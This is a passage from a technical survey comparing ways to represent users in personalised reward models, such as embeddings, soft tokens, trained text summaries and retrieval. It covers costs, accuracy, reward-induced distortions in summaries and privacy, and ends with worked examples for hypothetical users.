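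We also can't infer from the oracle's 98% how accurate a model that reads the profile could be. The oracle received the same list that Gemini had used to write the responses, and no one knows how much of that list a person's old posts reveal. Someone's earlier questions about films may not indicate what they need to hear about a problem with their supervisor. When the researchers trained a separate model to predict the list from the question and the profile, reward models regained the lost accuracy and often exceeded their scores without a profile. Some of that gain could come from the question alone, since a model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question usually want.

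### Longer histories

Ryan and colleagues point out that companies can collect hundreds of conversations per user, while public datasets with real people usually have fewer than 25 pairs per person. Community Alignment has many more pairs for its most active participants, but people's preferences can change during the time it takes to collect a longer record.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings of everyday preferences, such as food and work style. Participants also named a planned event and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, but an embedding that averages over a long history would blur any real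 changes in preference.

The researchers used these figures to simulate 360 users with six months of conversations each, about 163,000 tokens per user. In a typical question, the model must choose which of five responses suits the user now, after a life event has changed a preference the user stated earlier. The best of 25 language models, all given the full history, answered 52.8% correctly. The models tended to pick the response that fitted the old preference. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, while removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help.

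More information about a user doesn't always lead to answers they like better, either. In the study of people's own ChatGPT questions, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that participants preferred an answer written with their personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and one written without them in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A reward model for these users would have to predict when they want a personal answer, and even a complete list of their interests may not be enough to predict that.

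## Choosing a user representation for a personalised reward model

Developers can represent a user with a single embedding, several vectors, a text summary, examples retrieved from the user's history, or a combination. Extra information about a user often adds little accuracy, so they have good reason to start with whichever working option takes the least compute.

### What each option costs and loses

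A single embedding adds almost no computation to scoring a response, but it tends to lose preferences that didn't vary among the training users, such as a liking for rabbits when the model was trained on preferences about cats and dogs.

Several vectors can hold more than a single embedding. Developers usually supply them as soft tokens, which are learned vectors placed in a model's input where the vectors for words would go. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes how a recommender system makes a fixed number of soft tokens from text of any length. Each token starts as a learned query, which is used to compute a weighted average of the encoded text, with most weight on the parts that match the query.

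*Latent Personal Memory* makes the soft tokens depend on the question as well. It stores a matrix of about 65,000 numbers per user, and the embedding of each new question determines the weight of each row. The system trains the matrix to help a frozen language model predict successive chunks of the user's history. This requires no preference pairs, but each new user needs a separate training run.

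In a test with 20 users and about 26,000 tokens of history each, the matrix method answered 48.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The same eight-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% with the full history and 44.5% with eight retrieved passages. The matrix method took 0.9 seconds per question, compared with 3.8 seconds for the full history and 1.8 for retrieval. It nearly matched the full history on questions about why users had changed a preference, but it scored 35.6% on recalling facts, compared with 52.7% for retrieval. In a second test, on the details of long conversations, it scored 33% and the full history scored 71%. Soft tokens therefore seem better at storing a person's tendencies than exact facts.

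Retrieval has the opposite weakness. It keeps the whole history and searches it for passages that resemble the current prompt, so it can miss a preference that applies to every topic, such as a liking for short answers. *CoPersona* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving a language model soft tokens for the user's general tastes, together with past interactions that share keywords with the prompt.

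The table gives rough costs from these systems and from the text summaries discussed below.

| Representation | Storage per user | Added to each input | What it tends to lose | Can the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single embedding | 2 KB | At most one position | Preferences that didn't vary in training | Only by making more choices |
| Soft tokens from a matrix | 260 KB | 8 positions | Exact facts | Not directly |
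| Text summary | Under 2 KB | 50 to 320 tokens | Whatever its training didn't reward | Yes |
| Retrieved examples | Whole history | About 1,800 tokens | Tastes unrelated to the topic | Yes, item by item |
| Summary and retrieved examples | Whole history and summary | About 2,000 tokens | Details that both miss | Yes |

A 50-word summary takes up about 275 bytes, less than a 512-number embedding, so the embedding's advantage is in processing, not storage.

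### Training a text profile

An untrained summarizer isn't optimised to keep the details that help predict the user's choices. *RLPF* trains it by giving its summary to a frozen language model, which picks the user's next film, book or place from four options. The reward is 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for brevity. The resulting summaries were 74% shorter than the lists of 50 past activities they replaced, and predictions from them were 12% better on average. The summaries also beat those from an untrained summarizer in 16 of 19 tests on other tasks or datasets. By contrast, a model fine-tuned directly to predict the next activity was 94% accurate at that task but failed completely at the others.

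BLUE, the system in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, adds a reward from an embedding model. A one-billion-parameter language model writes several candidate profiles of a user, and a frozen embedding model turns each into a vector. The total reward for a profile p is

reward = correct(p) + R(p) + R(p with the last 10 items).

The first term is 1 if the language model can pick the user's next purchase from a list using only the profile. R is high when the user's vector is closer to the next item's vector than to other items' vectors, and when that item's vector is closer to this user's vector than to other users' vectors. Computing R both with and without recent items rewards profiles that are useful alone and profiles that add information beyond those items.

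BLUE was trained on clothing purchases and tested on other data, including books and reviews of local places. The embedding model had to rank the user's next item among 100 candidates, and a larger language model had to predict the user's rating of an item.

| Information about the user | Books: next item in top ten | Places: next item in top ten | Books: rating error | Places: rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
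| Full history | 25.6% | 24.2% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last 10 items | 21.5% | 34.2% | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| BLUE profile | 46.6% | 36.7% | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| BLUE profile and last 10 items | 51.6% | 43.6% | 0.87 | 1.11 |

BLUE's profile improved rankings but predicted ratings poorly, though adding the user's last 10 items recovered most of the loss in rating accuracy. BLUE's rewards depend only on which item comes next, so a profile could omit whether the user rates generously or harshly without lowering the reward. A Bradley-Terry reward model wouldn't need that fact, because a user's generosity shifts both scores equally, but training could also drop a fact that the reward model does need.

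On BLUE's clothing data, removing the embedding reward lowered the share of next items ranked in the top ten from 30.6% to 25.2%. Removing the text reward barely affected ranking, but the share of next-item questions that the language model answered correctly fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The embedding reward also helped with these questions, so a profile that produces a good vector can also be more useful as text. BLUE's data are purchases and reviews, but a reward model could use the same scheme by treating the user's chosen response as the next item and the rejected one as an alternative. These results don't show how well that would work.

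### How the reward can distort a summary

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained summaries of LinkedIn members from their profiles, professional records, searches and job applications. A frozen language model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Another used the model's confidence. If the member applied, the reward was

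log P(yes) − log P(no),

and if they didn't, it was the same quantity with the sign reversed.

The confidence reward produced summaries that focused on the member's recent activity and neglected the other sources. In one example, the summary of a system administrator repeated that the member had applied for similar jobs and described their relevance to such jobs as "extremely high". It omitted most of the member's specific skills, which the summarizer trained with the simpler reward included. Arora's group suggest that the confidence reward taught the summarizer to favor whatever most increased the reader's confidence over details with smaller effects.

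PLUS and POPI, another summary method, also use log probabilities, but in a form that should be less prone to this problem. The reward in PLUS is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which rises little once that probability is high. Raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04 to this reward, but adds 1.65 to LinkedIn's, which the researchers capped at 6.

Trained summaries can also contain guesses. LinkedIn's summarizer inferred that a teacher was proficient in Microsoft Office from a profile that gave only a current role and education. Such a guess may help prediction, but it appears in the summary as fact. The summaries also grew rapidly without a length penalty, because longer ones earned higher rewards.

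With the simpler reward, the summaries raised the score of LinkedIn's engagement predictor from 0.743 to 0.769 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An embedding reached 0.745, but the researchers added it only at the predictor's last layer, which may have limited its effect. In a two-week test on live traffic, the summaries increased job applications by 1.2%.

### Two vectors that steer retrieval

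Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, combine readable records with vectors in a system called VARS. A small language model turns conversations into cards that state a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". Preferences that apply everywhere go straight into the assistant's prompt, up to a limit of ten. For the rest, a frozen model scores how relevant each card's note is to the user's question, and VARS adds a personal bonus:

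score = relevance + (a·z_long + b·z_short) · v_card.

Each vector has 256 numbers, and a and b are fixed weights. The long-term vector z_long carries over between sessions, while z_short resets to zero at the start of each session and gives less weight to older feedback from that session.

VARS learns both vectors from the user's next message, counting words such as "thanks" as positive feedback and words such as "redo" as negative. When the feedback is better than usual, it moves the vectors towards the cards it used and away from the average of the candidates. When the feedback is worse than usual, it moves them the other way. It makes a smaller change when the fault was probably in the answer rather than in the choice of cards.

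Hao's group tested VARS on mathematics and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each with 60 sessions and an average of 43 preferences. VARS completed 55.2% of tasks and ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions. Retrieval without the vectors did worse (52.0% and 44.3%) than an assistant with no memory (54.3% and 29.2%). An assistant that wrote a text reflection after each session completed 54.4% of tasks. VARS's lead over that assistant could easily be chance, though users wrote slightly fewer words with VARS and it ran out of turns less often.

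It's unclear how much the user vectors contributed to the 18-point drop in sessions that ran out of turns. After 60 sessions, the long-term vectors had an average length of only 0.0033. The bonus can't exceed the product of the user vector's length and the card vector's, so unless the card vectors are long or the weights very large, z_long could only reorder cards that were nearly tied. It's hard to see how that would produce such a large drop. The similarity of two users' long-term vectors also had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overlap in their preferences.

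The design still has the practical advantage that users can read and delete the cards, while the opaque vectors affect only which cards the assistant sees. Users would need to do some editing, because only 38% of the preferences the small model extracted in a separate test were correct.

### Finding where a system loses accuracy

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train one language model to summarize a user and another to write responses from the summary. The second model isn't a reward model, but its training loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with a response scoring higher the more likely the model makes it relative to a reference model. The researchers show that the average loss splits into three terms. Let Y be the user's choice, x the prompt with its two responses, and z the summary. Then

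average loss = H(Y | x) − I(Y; z | x) + generator error.

The second term, summary informativeness, is how much the summary would reduce an ideal reader's uncertainty about the choice. Generator error is how far the actual model's predictions are from the ideal reader's. The same formula applies to a reward decoder that takes an embedding as z.

Adding and subtracting the information in the user's full data D makes the formula more useful for diagnosis:

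average loss = H(Y | x, D) + [I(Y; D | x) − I(Y; z | x)] + reader error.

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even with all the user's data, partly because people choose inconsistently. The part in brackets is the loss from compression. A developer can investigate reader error by keeping z fixed and training a better reader. They can estimate the compression loss by training an equally capable reader on the full data, although a long history may be harder to read.

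On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, POPI's summaries gave 54.6% accuracy with a frozen generator for users with mixed kinds of data. Fine-tuning the generator on the same summaries raised accuracy to 71.1%, so reader error must have been large, though the generator may also have learned what most users like. A generator fine-tuned on the uncompressed data reached 74.6%, which suggests that the summaries had lost something useful. For users whose only data were preference pairs, the fine-tuned generators reached 52.5% with summaries and 56.0% with uncompressed data, so those pairs helped little even without compression.

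The two losses aren't fully independent, because a summarizer can adapt to the model that uses its summaries. Alternating between training POPI's summarizer and its generator gave almost the same accuracy as POPI's usual method, 79.4% compared with 80.2%. But the original, untrained generator scored 57.8% with the resulting summaries, compared with 69.4% with the usual ones. The summaries had also grown from 223 tokens to 2,048. They had partly become a code specific to the generator trained alongside them, which is also a risk with PLUS. POPI normally avoids this by training the summarizer first, against a frozen generator, but the summarizer may then drop information that a better generator could have used.

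Before improving any of these parts, a developer should check that the system uses the information about the user at all. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared how well several personalised reward models, including VPL and PReF, selected the best of 64 candidate texts. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters or past examples changed the quality score by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no point in enlarging the embedding until such a swap affects the score.

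### The case for text and the case for vectors

A text summary of a user's preferences can work with models that took no part in training. POPI's summaries, written by a three-billion-parameter model, improved the responses of eight other frozen models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. On explanations for readers with different levels of education, a language model judged the personalised response better 71% of the time on average, compared with 64% when the summaries came from a 90-billion-parameter model not trained for the task. The benefit was much smaller on role-play with complex characters, where the figure was 53% and the summaries made Claude's responses worse.

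*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) also argues for text summaries that any model can use. Arora's group point out that replacing an embedding encoder changes what the numbers mean, so the developer has to recompute every embedding and retrain the models that use them. LinkedIn's pipeline can summarize 25 million members in a 12-hour run on 16 GPUs. Summarizing all 1.4 billion members again would take 56 such runs, but replacing the model that reads the summaries doesn't require this.

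POPI was also more accurate than three embedding methods that used the same generator and training loss. On the explanations, it reached 80.1%, compared with 64.8% for the best embedding method. The gap was 3 points on media reviews and 5 on role-play. As with PLUS and VPL, the encoders were unequal, since only POPI had a language model read the user's past pairs.

The case for vectors is strongest when they are short and the decoder is simple. The base functions need to score each response only once, and personalising those scores then takes only a few multiplications per user. A language model that reads summaries has to process the response again for every user.

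A list of weights also makes uncertainty easy to calculate, which helps in choosing what to ask next. Shenfeld and colleagues keep a matrix H that records how much each past comparison revealed about a user's weights w:

H = λI + Σ σ′(w · δ_s) δ_s δ_sᵀ.

Here δ_s is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison s, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is greatest when the model gives both responses an equal chance of being chosen. The starting value λI keeps the weights from becoming too large when there is little data. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference δ is proportional to √(δᵀ H⁻¹ δ), and the system has the user compare the pair with the greatest uncertainty.

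In a simulation based on PRISM, responses adapted with PReF after five comparisons beat ordinary ones 77% of the time. Responses based on the instructions participants had written for themselves did so 62% of the time. A language model judged the responses, so real people might not agree.

Text systems can choose questions too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) represents a user as a list of criteria, such as level of detail, with a preferred value for each. Its method learns from other users how these preferences go together, then asks about the criterion whose answer should reveal the most about the rest. Choosing good questions therefore requires a model of what remains uncertain, but the profile can be readable.

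### Privacy

Programs can recover names and much of the wording from some text embeddings, so a developer should protect an embedding of someone's messages as carefully as the messages themselves. A few weights on shared features reveal much less. They may show that Ana likes formal answers, but none of the features would normally record her employer's name.

Anyone who obtains a text summary can read it, including an outside company whose model processes it. But the user can also read it and remove a sentence before the system sends it anywhere. POPI reports that the summaries inspected mostly described style and topics, though nothing in the training prevents a summary from including personal details.

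Retrieval exposes the most if someone steals the data, because it stores the full history. It makes deletion simple, provided the developer also deletes or rewrites anything computed from the removed passage. In VARS, for example, deleting a card doesn't undo its past influence on the user's vectors. Hao and colleagues recommend the same access controls and deletion rules for cards and vectors as for the conversations they came from. With *Latent Personal Memory*, each user's matrix could in principle stay on their own device while the shared network learns from everyone.

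### Ten comparisons or a long history

If Ana has made only ten comparisons, a short list of weights is a sensible way to represent her preferences. The developer should start from the average user's weights and penalise departures from them, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for image-generator users who have made few choices. In tests by Eldagla and colleagues, fitting a personal part to five choices slightly lowered accuracy.

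Suppose Ana chose the more formal response in eight of ten pairs, the two responses in each pair differ by one point of formality, and the average user has no preference between them. Without a penalty, the best-fitting weight on formality is ln(8/2) = 1.39, which predicts that she picks the more formal response 80% of the time. Adding a penalty of ½b² for a weight of b lowers the weight to 0.90 and the prediction to 71%. The penalty matters even more when she has made fewer choices. If she had made only two, both formal, the unpenalised weight would be infinite, while the penalised model would predict 66%.

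The system should ask about warmth next, because with λ = 1 the uncertainty formula gives 1 for a pair that differs by one point in warmth and about 0.57 for another pair that differs by one point in formality. It could also show Ana a labelled slider for each weight so that she can correct it directly. *PerSPL* suggests supplementing scarce data by having the model label other responses on her behalf and training on the labels it is most confident about. That adds no new evidence about Ana and could reinforce an early mistake.

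Ben has 100 conversations totalling 100,000 tokens, in which he often explains what he wants. That is too much text to compress into one vector, and processing it all for every response would take too much compute. The developer could keep the history as dated text, train a summarizer to describe Ben's stable preferences in about 150 tokens, and retrieve a few relevant passages for each prompt. With about 1,800 tokens of passages, the reward model would process about 2% of the history each time. The summary could record that Ben likes short answers, and retrieval could find his remark that jokes belong in stories but not in work emails. Dates help the system prefer a recent statement to an older one that contradicts it.

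Ma and colleagues found that adding raw user profiles made general reward models less accurate, so the developer should train Ben's reward model on inputs in this format. The summarizer's reward should come from choices on many subjects, including some made well after the history it summarizes. Ben should be able to see the summary and correct any wrong guesses. The developer should also test the reward model on many users like Ben, comparing its accuracy with the summary alone, with retrieval added, and with another user's data in place of their own. If retrieval doesn't improve accuracy, leaving it out would cut the extra text in each input by more than 90%.
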